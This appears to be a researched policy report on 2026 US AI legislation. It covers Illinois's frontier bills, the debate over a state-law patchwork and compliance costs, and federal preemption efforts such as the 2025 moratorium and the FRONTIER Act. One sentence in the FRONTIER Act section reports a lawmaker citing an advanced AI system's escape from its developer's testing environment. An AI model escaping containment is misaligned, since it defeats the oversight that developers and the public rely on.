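In 2026, Illinois considered three different approaches to AI catastrophes. The first was SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444*, the bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met certain conditions, mainly publishing reports on safety, security and transparency. Critical harms included death or serious injury on a large scale. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $100 million of computing, a definition that would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

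A person injured by a product can often recover damages by proving only that the maker was careless. Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless would have escaped liability, even for a disaster, if it had published the required reports. The state bill would therefore have reduced companies' liability, and a group opposed to strict regulation might have welcomed it.

Tomolia (2026) reported in April, in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, that OpenAI backed the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought it was unlikely to pass, and Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) reproduces his claim that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The advocates ran the poll and asked about an exemption without the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition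 to this bill. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) also thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate had sent it to a panel on AI and social media in February, and it was still there in April.

Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, whereas SB 3444 would have reduced liability. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose money or executives support rival political networks, disagreed over liability, but neither company's position can be taken as a network's position. Leading the Future has no known position on either bill.

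Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It closely follows California's and New York's laws and adds the first state requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It sets no new rules on liability for catastrophes, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins notes that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

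Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that SB 315 also contains a preemption clause, which bars cities and counties from regulating AI and reserves that power for the state. Illinois thus prevented differing local rules while adding a requirement that other states did not have.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill fiercely, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's endorsement of it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Leading the Future does not appear to have spoken for or against it, although Illinois was one of the four states it chose for its launch.

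### Chatbots and children's safety

CNBC found that Leading the Future and Public First Action agreed on the need to protect children online, but did not connect that agreement to any state bill. It is unclear whether Leading the Future has supported or opposed a particular state law on chatbots or children's use of AI.

OpenAI has again been more specific than Leading the Future, supporting California's SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom. The bill, which covers AI products used by young people, would require companies to determine a user's age, address safety risks before offering a product to children, undergo independent audits and give parents tools to limit use. OpenAI's support fits its proposal to leave youth protection to the states. Leading the Future has not publicly adopted that proposal.

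### Opposition to all state rules, or to the strictest?

The table sets out the group's known positions and marks OpenAI's separately.

| Law | Main duty or effect | Group's position | Source of that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocols before release; no release of unsafe models; fines up to $30 million | Opposed | Moffatt and Vlasto's statement, in Newsio |
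| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours; fines up to $3 million | Supports | Vlasto, paraphrased by CNBC |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Audits, liability and the ability to shut down models | None at the time; later implied disapproval | Comparison with the RAISE Act, in Newsio |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | None found; OpenAI first sought exemptions, then a stricter law | For OpenAI: Lehane and The Next Web |
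| Colorado AI Act and SB 26-189 | First a duty of care for high-risk systems; now transparency and consumer rights | Unclear | None established |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits on developers' liability for catastrophes | None known; OpenAI supports | For OpenAI: Tomolia |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Safety plans, incident reports and liability for harm to children | None known | None established |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety frameworks and annual outside audits | None found; OpenAI supports | For OpenAI: Crowell & Moring |
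| California SB 1119 | Protections for young users of AI | Unclear; OpenAI supports | For OpenAI: OpenAI |

The group's support for the amended RAISE Act suggests that it objects to state AI rules much stricter than an emerging common template, rather than to all state AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing the "same core regulatory template". The group attacked New York's bill when it departed from that template and accepted it after Hochul brought it close. The group could have kept calling the law part of a patchwork, since New York still has its own regulator and deadlines.

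However, the evidence for this pattern comes almost entirely from one law, and Illinois's SB 315 fits the pattern poorly. Its annual audit requirement is a larger addition to California's text than anything that survived in New York, so a group defending a common standard had good reason to object. The group's apparent silence may mean that it now tolerates stricter state laws, that it did not want a public quarrel with OpenAI, or that it preferred to spend its effort on congressional elections.

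The group still wanted a federal law after accepting New York's. In May 2026, two months after Hochul signed the amendments, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the super PAC's stated main goal was to elect candidates who supported federal AI policy, to avoid a fragmented state-by-state approach. The three Democrats it had just endorsed had all said that AI needed regulation. OpenAI has been more open about supporting both state laws and a federal one. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised support for state safety legislation "until Congress acts". Leading the Future has not publicly said that it would support state laws until a federal one passes.

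## Is a patchwork of state laws a problem? The arguments and the studies

Leading the Future has complained about a "patchwork" of state laws since its launch, but it does not appear to have published a study of the harm one causes. The fuller case comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, technology trade associations, startup groups and free-market think tanks. Their argument for a single federal rule has five premises:

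1. State AI laws are numerous and conflict with one another.
2. Complying with them costs enough to slow AI development, above all at small companies.
3. That cost weakens the United States in its competition with China.
4. AI models cross state lines, so Congress is the right body to regulate them.
5. A federal rule would protect the public at least as well as the state laws it displaced.

Anyone who doubts the last premise has a reason to prefer a federal floor to a ceiling, even if all the others are true.

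### How many state AI laws there are

The number of pending AI-related bills is usually given as "more than 1,000". Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group, cited that figure to Senate leaders in May 2025 and said companies risked "conflicting rules in every jurisdiction". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the same figure before Congress. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* counts almost 50 pending measures in California and more than 130 in New York.

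These are counts of bills, and most bills fail. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. Of these, 27 imposed no duties on anyone, 22 applied only to government's own use of AI, and 67 dealt with particular misuses, especially deepfakes. Only 28, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, placed specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI, and most of the 28 were narrow.

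Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills behind the 1,000+ figure in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He judged that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI and that roughly 90 percent of the rest set no specific requirements for developers. He wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered to frontier development. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, also thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Ball worked for an administration that wanted to preempt state AI laws, so he had no obvious reason to understate the number.

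Other trackers use different criteria for what to count. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect private-sector AI. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, covers three years of enacted laws. Hayden was answering David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 bills as evidence of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". Engine, an advocacy group for startups, gives the number of bills for 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen (2026) gives New York University's count of laws for the same year in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

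| Source | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws with duties for private AI developers or deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 28 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210, private-sector AI only | 20, including some awaiting signature | Not counted separately |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | Not counted | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| Brennen | 2025 | Not counted | 159 | Not counted |
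| Brennen | January 1 to July 1, 2026 | Not counted | 109 | Not counted |
| Engine | 2026 sessions | More than 1,500, in 45 states | Not counted | Not counted |

The number of state AI bills is growing faster than the number enacted. In 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1, slightly more than by the same date in 2026, according to Brennen's count.

A few laws could still be a serious burden. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber of Commerce, argue that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If so, one strict law in a large state matters more than many bills that failed to pass.

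### How far the laws conflict

Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if a company cannot obey both. If they merely differ, the company can usually follow the stricter one everywhere, at some cost. Adler asked critics of the state laws to point to contradictions instead of implying them from the number of bills.

There are few obvious contradictions among the state laws on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares six state bills, including the enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois, with European rules and voluntary industry standards. All of them call for a safety framework that is published in some form, an assessment of dangerous capabilities and steps to reduce the risks. In its final text, New York also adopted California's lower threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophe.

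The laws still differ in some ways. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, Illinois requires audits, and California protects whistleblowers at AI companies, while New York dropped similar protections from its bill. A developer can meet all of these requirements at once. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as a "coherent compliance regime" and predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

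Industry groups disagreed about whether New York had made the patchwork better or worse. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York City, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". American Innovators Network, a startup group, appreciated Hochul's changes in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but said the law still added to "a growing patchwork" for small developers.

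Chatbot laws are better evidence for the supporters' case. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. According to Engine, a new Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, among other things, and allows damages of $150,000. A company can meet Washington's rule by adding notices and safety features, but it might have to change how it trains its model to comply with Tennessee's law, if Engine describes that law correctly.

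Brennen found that most of the 14 chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026 built on the 2025 laws of California and New York, and that the main partisan split was over age verification and parental supervision. A federal law might leave many of these differences in place, because many chatbot laws are meant to protect children, and both OpenAI and a16z have proposed that states keep a role in doing so.

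Hiring software is a more technical example. New York City requires audits that measure how often a tool selects people from different demographic groups, whereas Colorado's original AI Act required impact assessments without naming a metric. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) explains that an employer might combine a résumé reader audited for New York with a ranking tool documented for Colorado, and that no rule covers how to put the two together. But Colorado repealed its assessment requirement before it took effect, which weakens the example.

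Data privacy law, a mature patchwork, suggests that a common template reduces companies' legal work but doesn't eliminate it. Twenty states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws in force by January 2026, and most follow Virginia's pattern. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), national companies generally align with California, but they still have to reconcile twenty definitions of terms such as "sale" and "sensitive data".

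Some opponents of state regulation do not welcome convergence. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats copying between states as the spread of misguided mandates, and one of its examples is New York following California on frontier AI. On that view, fifty identical strict laws would be no improvement over a patchwork.

### What compliance costs

The cost of the patchwork is the difference between what companies spend to comply with many differing state laws and what they would spend under one federal law. The best-known estimates mostly cover the cost of regulation itself, and none calculates this difference.

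The Chamber of Commerce has published the largest job figures, which build on a study of Colorado's original AI Act by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market research group. The institute assumed that production costs would rise by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, health care and insurance. Using an economic model called REMI, it estimated that Colorado would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. Crenshaw and Richards apply the same approach to the whole country. They estimate that a 0.17 percent slowdown in small businesses' AI investment could mean 92,000 fewer jobs, and that a 1 percent fall in productivity could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less economic output by 2030.

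The 1 percent cost increase in the Colorado study is an assumption, which the institute chose to show what "even a minimal cost burden" would do. Nobody could have measured the real figure, because the law never took effect. The Chamber's calculation also has little to do with differences between states. It assumes that Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, so a uniform federal law with the same requirements would produce the same losses in the model. The estimate is an argument against strict rules like Colorado's, but not a reason to prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones.

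A law can affect investment before it takes effect. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report as evidence that the act helped to start a "tech-exodus". The article's estimate of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs at risk matches the Common Sense Institute's results for the technology sector, so it is probably not independent evidence.

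Another common claim is that compliance makes up about 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025), a trade group, attributes the figure to a study funded by the European Union. It appears to be the same figure that *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces to a 2021 estimate for the EU AI Act, where 17 percent was the upper limit. That estimate predates the American laws in dispute and concerns a single set of rules for the whole EU, so it cannot show what fragmentation costs. In a comment reported by S&P Global, the App Association acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

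PerceptIn, a startup that makes self-driving vehicles, spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment, compared with about $150,000 on research and development, according to *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* in the HKS Student Policy Review. But PerceptIn worked in several countries and needed permits to put vehicles on the road. Its compliance spending also included a marketing campaign to persuade a regulator to move faster. A company selling a chatbot or a hiring tool in several American states would face quite different costs.

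California's official estimates are more relevant to ordinary businesses. The state's assessment of its rules on automated decisions assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the necessary changes. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year, according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. The assessors said they based the estimates on their "own understanding" of how the rules would change existing duties. Economists criticized the agency's figures as too low, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*. These sums cover only one state's rules. They would hardly matter to OpenAI but could matter a good deal to a company with five employees.

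The Chamber has also surveyed small businesses, and CIO Dive reports that 65 percent were worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if faced with rules like those in Colorado and California. These results show that the worry is widespread and growing, but they don't measure what any business has spent, and the question about worry covered much more than AI laws.

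Two other estimates are larger. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, estimated that stricter AI rules, in Florida or elsewhere, could cost the state $38 billion. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion. CCIA argues in part that differences between state laws might force contractors to certify one model for California and another for New York, and that contractors would pass the cost on to taxpayers. But the frontier laws in those two states do not require separate models, and CCIA's figure also includes the benefit of avoiding strict rules in particular states.

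The claim about small companies is the most plausible part of the cost argument, even without a good estimate of the cost. Legal advice costs a startup about as much as a large company, and the startup has less revenue to pay for it. The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that the largest companies can treat state differences as "a manageable cost of doing business" while startups cannot. The revenue threshold in the frontier laws partly addresses this concern. Engine replies that rules for the largest models still affect the startups that build on them, but does not estimate how much.

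AI may also reduce these costs. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) expects AI to automate some compliance tasks and suggests that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do much of that work, though it says regulation can stay costly even then. Automation would probably help most with paperwork, such as preparing similar reports for several states, and least where a law forbids a product.

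### The China argument

Other advocates share Leading the Future's concern about China. Thierer told Congress that allowing a patchwork would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot". The Fortune article contrasts American startups with Chinese companies that work under one national framework. Its author concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation", but says its advantage is "coherent rules that don't change at state lines".

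Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and the cost estimates above do not establish it. A study would need to show that state laws delayed American models or drove away investment, and that the delay was large enough to matter in a race that also depends on chips, energy and skilled researchers.

Investment figures give the argument little support. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States led the world in private AI investment in 2024, with about $100 billion, and that its funding for generative AI exceeded that of China, Britain and the EU combined. States had passed 131 AI laws by then. But the figures are a weak test of the argument, because few of those laws imposed requirements on developers, and the laws on frontier models came later.

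The frontier laws could help or hurt the United States in its competition with China. Because the laws use a revenue test, American companies may have duties that Chinese rivals do not. But CSIS notes that nearly all the frameworks it compared require companies to protect their models from unauthorized access. A rival that stole a frontier model could save years of work, so a duty to prevent theft might protect the American lead. Both effects are conjectural, and the China argument is best treated as an unmeasured risk.

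### Whether Congress is the right body

AI companies offer the same model in every state, and training a separate one for each would be impractical. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* says AI systems "inherently operate across state lines" and notes that Congress has stepped in before when state rules threatened national markets. There is also a democratic objection to state control, which Thierer put bluntly: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." A person in Ohio cannot vote against a California legislator whose law shapes the products sold in Ohio.

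Defenders of state laws reply that many of the harms are local. An insurer may use a model from another state, for instance, to help deny a local patient's claim. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to House leaders, more than 100 organizations pointed to AI's use in hiring, housing, health care and policing. States already regulate much of this activity. In the first half of 2026, they enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, and Brennen found that Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington were both among the states that did so.

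States can also try different approaches. CSIS calls the states "test beds" and observes that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones became law. The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 did not return in any of the later frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and Colorado dropped its duty of care. Cato Institute's *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* objects that state experiments "can bubble over" and disrupt business elsewhere. That is a fair point about a law in force in a state as large as California, but these failed experiments ended before they could have much effect.

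Most states don't seem hostile to the technology either. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa write for AEI, which generally favors lighter regulation, but their *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (2026) describes most of the 2025 legislation as concrete problem-solving. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and they analyzed the 18 that had published reports. The reports emphasized benefits over risks. They also tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely, which gives some support to the view that a federal agency with more technical staff would do the job better.

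One argument for state laws is that states act faster than Congress. Congress considered major privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither, while the number of state privacy laws in force rose to twenty. If AI legislation goes the same way, the practical choice for several years may be between state rules and no rules.

The case for Congress setting the rules is strongest for how companies train and test frontier models, because those decisions affect every state at once, and weaker for how insurers, landlords and employers use AI. OpenAI and a16z make a similar distinction in their proposals.

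### Whether a federal rule would protect the public

A federal law could protect people better than state laws do, since it would also cover people in states with no AI laws, but that depends on what the law contains. Critics of the 2025 moratorium feared what Representative Ted Lieu called "preempting with nothing". The organizations that wrote to House leaders called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and said it would leave companies unaccountable even for deliberate harm. That was an overstatement if Alliance for the Future was right that states could still have enforced technology-neutral laws on consumer protection and civil rights. But the organizations also argued that regulators cannot easily enforce general laws against a system whose workings they cannot see.

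Supporters of a temporary pause say it would prompt Congress to act. Richards (2025), for the Chamber of Commerce, wrote that a ten-year moratorium would "give Congress time to develop a unified federal framework". Alliance for the Future called this "breathing room", and later argued that a pause would stop early state rules from becoming national standards before Congress had considered them.

A pause on state laws would give Congress time to legislate, but it could also remove one reason to do so. Companies that no longer faced state laws would have less to gain from a federal deal, and supporters of federal duties would have less to offer them. Congress has made its progress so far without a pause. In June 2026, after California and New York had passed their frontier laws, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that pairs similar federal duties with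 three years of preemption. CSIS notes that the draft follows the structure of the state laws. But state laws don't reliably lead to federal ones, since twenty state privacy laws have not yet produced a federal privacy law.

Many opponents of a moratorium, including Brad Carson of Public First, would accept preemption by a comprehensive federal law. Hayden, who rejects the claim that the patchwork is "dire", also calls preemption normal but wants states to remain free to pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Kristin O'Donoghue made a similar judgment in the title of her 2025 article "A Patchwork of State AI Regulation is Bad. A Moratorium is Worse", which *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites.

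The states have also provided a way to reduce duplication without preemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A federal rule as protective as the state ones could therefore spare companies some repeated work while the state laws stayed in force. A weaker federal rule would not qualify, so companies that wanted relief through one would need preemption.

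The trade associations have not softened their request. On December 1, 2026, CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, called a consistent national approach "essential" (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). But agreement on the terms may be harder after the midterms. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) says that members of the new Congress want heavier AI regulation, but President Trump can veto it. Londono sees an opening for light-touch federal rules. Rules light enough to escape a veto could well require less of developers than Illinois does, and if they also preempted the state laws, the public would lose some of its current protection.

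## Federal bills and votes: what each would have preempted

Members of Congress have tried several times since May 2025 to preempt state AI laws. Their first proposal would have stopped most state regulation of AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace it. The latest would preempt only state rules on catastrophic risks from AI models and replace them with federal rules that are stricter in some ways than any state's. None of these proposals has become law.

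### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans wrote the first proposal into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that also contained President Trump's tax cuts. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, the proposal would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category was especially broad, because an automated decision system can be any software that scores or ranks people, such as a tool that screens rental applications.

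The House text's main exceptions were for state laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and laws that carried criminal penalties. The moratorium placed no duties on AI companies.

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, without a separate vote on the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote alone could have changed the result, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have voted no.

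Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little bearing on federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. His first version would have required states to suspend their AI laws to receive their share of a $42 billion broadband program. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the procedure, raised concerns, Cruz tied the condition to a new $500 million fund instead. Democrats said the wording still put the $42 billion at risk.

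Under Cruz's version, a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the broadband money, so this was not strictly preemption. It also avoided the constitutional problem in *Murphy*, the sports betting case, because Congress may generally attach conditions to grants that states are free to refuse. A poorer state with many homes still waiting for broadband might have found the money hard to refuse.

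Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would block her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and opponents said companies would use this phrase to challenge the exempted laws. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise and sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

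Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision because it could no longer pass after the compromise collapsed. Still, its supporters had failed to hold a majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans.

Leading the Future launched almost two months later, so it has no record on this text. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium.

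### The attempt to use the defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Members of both parties are reluctant to vote against it, so it often includes unrelated provisions that might not pass alone.

The leaders never published the preemption text they wanted to add to the defense bill, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell how long the preemption would last, which state laws it would spare or whether it would include any federal duties. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In early December, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

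Build American AI's $10 million campaign matched the defense bill attempt more closely than any other. Its advertisements and calls to lawmakers' offices began while congressional leaders were still looking for votes. But the group asked for a national policy in general terms and does not appear to have endorsed any particular wording for the bill. Federal lobbying disclosure rules cover paid lobbyists who contact officials directly, not campaigns that prompt the public to call, so the group did not have to report what callers asked for.

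The campaign did not save the proposal. Scalise gave up on putting it in the defense bill little more than a week after the advertisements began, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they worked.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing a bill. Two more members from each party joined them, including Erin Houchin of Indiana, who made much the same argument as Leading the Future. She warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the country behind China (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

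For three years, the 269-page draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" includes everything a developer does or directs before deploying a model. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies sell and use AI after release. The moratorium, by contrast, would have stopped a state from setting special rules for an insurer's use of AI as well as for the company that trained the model.

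The draft also included federal duties, most of them modeled on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Frontier model developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. Every six months, a licensed outside auditor would have to check whether the developer had followed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate.

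The audits would have gone further than those in Illinois, which are annual and do not require a licensed auditor. In other respects the draft was weaker than New York's law. Developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York, although they would have had to report incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. FPF notes that this could be less severe than New York's penalty, which can reach $3 million for each repeat violation.

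*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would raise leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection to "nationwide standards". The office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized" and said state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. But Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. In either case, the state could no longer apply its own rule or make it stricter.

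The draft offered no clear replacement for some state laws. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's transparency reports would cover matters such as a model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but FPF does not list training data among their contents.

The federal disclosure and audit duties would also expire after three years. If Congress did nothing by then, states would regain their powers, and companies would lose the preemption but no longer have the federal duties. Both sides would therefore have a reason to negotiate again before the deadline, whereas the ten-year moratorium would have given companies little reason to negotiate.

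### Why both sides attacked the June draft

Many Democrats thought the draft preempted too much. House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it within hours, although the draft incorporated several bills by Democrats, including two by Ted Lieu. In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The short statement did not mention preemption.

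Brad Carson, who leads the rival Public First network and is president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

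The draft contained substantial federal duties and left most state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection alone, though it might have weakened some of them. Some critics overstated their case. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, for example, said the draft traded those laws away "for nothing in return", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right American Action Forum, questioned where development ends and deployment begins. For instance, a state might require a chatbot to respond safely when a user mentions suicide. If the company could comply only by retraining the model, it could argue in court that the law regulated development.

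Many Republicans had the opposite complaint, that the draft preempted too little. It would have displaced state laws on frontier AI for only three years, and those laws already closely resemble one another. Companies would still have faced different state rules on hiring software, health insurance and chatbots, where states differ most.

The draft's federal duties were another obstacle on the right. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of putting strict requirements on companies. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose companies' trade secrets. Some Republican critics wanted broader preemption, but Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

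The sponsors had tried to trade federal duties for preemption, but the trade offered neither side much. Democrats could already point to similar duties in three large states whose laws would influence the whole industry. The federal duties would have been new mainly in the rest of the country, and for three years the states could not have strengthened them.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the same four supporters. It kept the draft's rules for frontier models but dropped most other subjects, such as workforce policy. In a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Houchin cited an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as a reason to act.

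The bill would bar states from enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they must disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could still apply general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchase and use of AI (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026).

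The word "new" is ambiguous. The duties in New York's and Illinois's laws already exist on paper, so a court could in theory decide that they are not new and that the states may keep them. The sponsors clearly intended otherwise, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

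The clause covers more than its purpose requires because it protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computational operations. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to disclose how it manages catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would not require that disclosure either.

The section on incident reports also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without clearly limiting them to catastrophes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. For example, if a state required the developer of a medical AI system to report dangerous errors, the developer might argue that only the federal government could demand such reports.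 The exception for laws on the use of AI might not cover this requirement, because it does not allow states to impose duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual independent audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor. The $1 billion spending threshold would cover some companies that raise large sums from investors but sell little. New York's law exempts those companies from its heaviest duties because its threshold is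 based on revenue.

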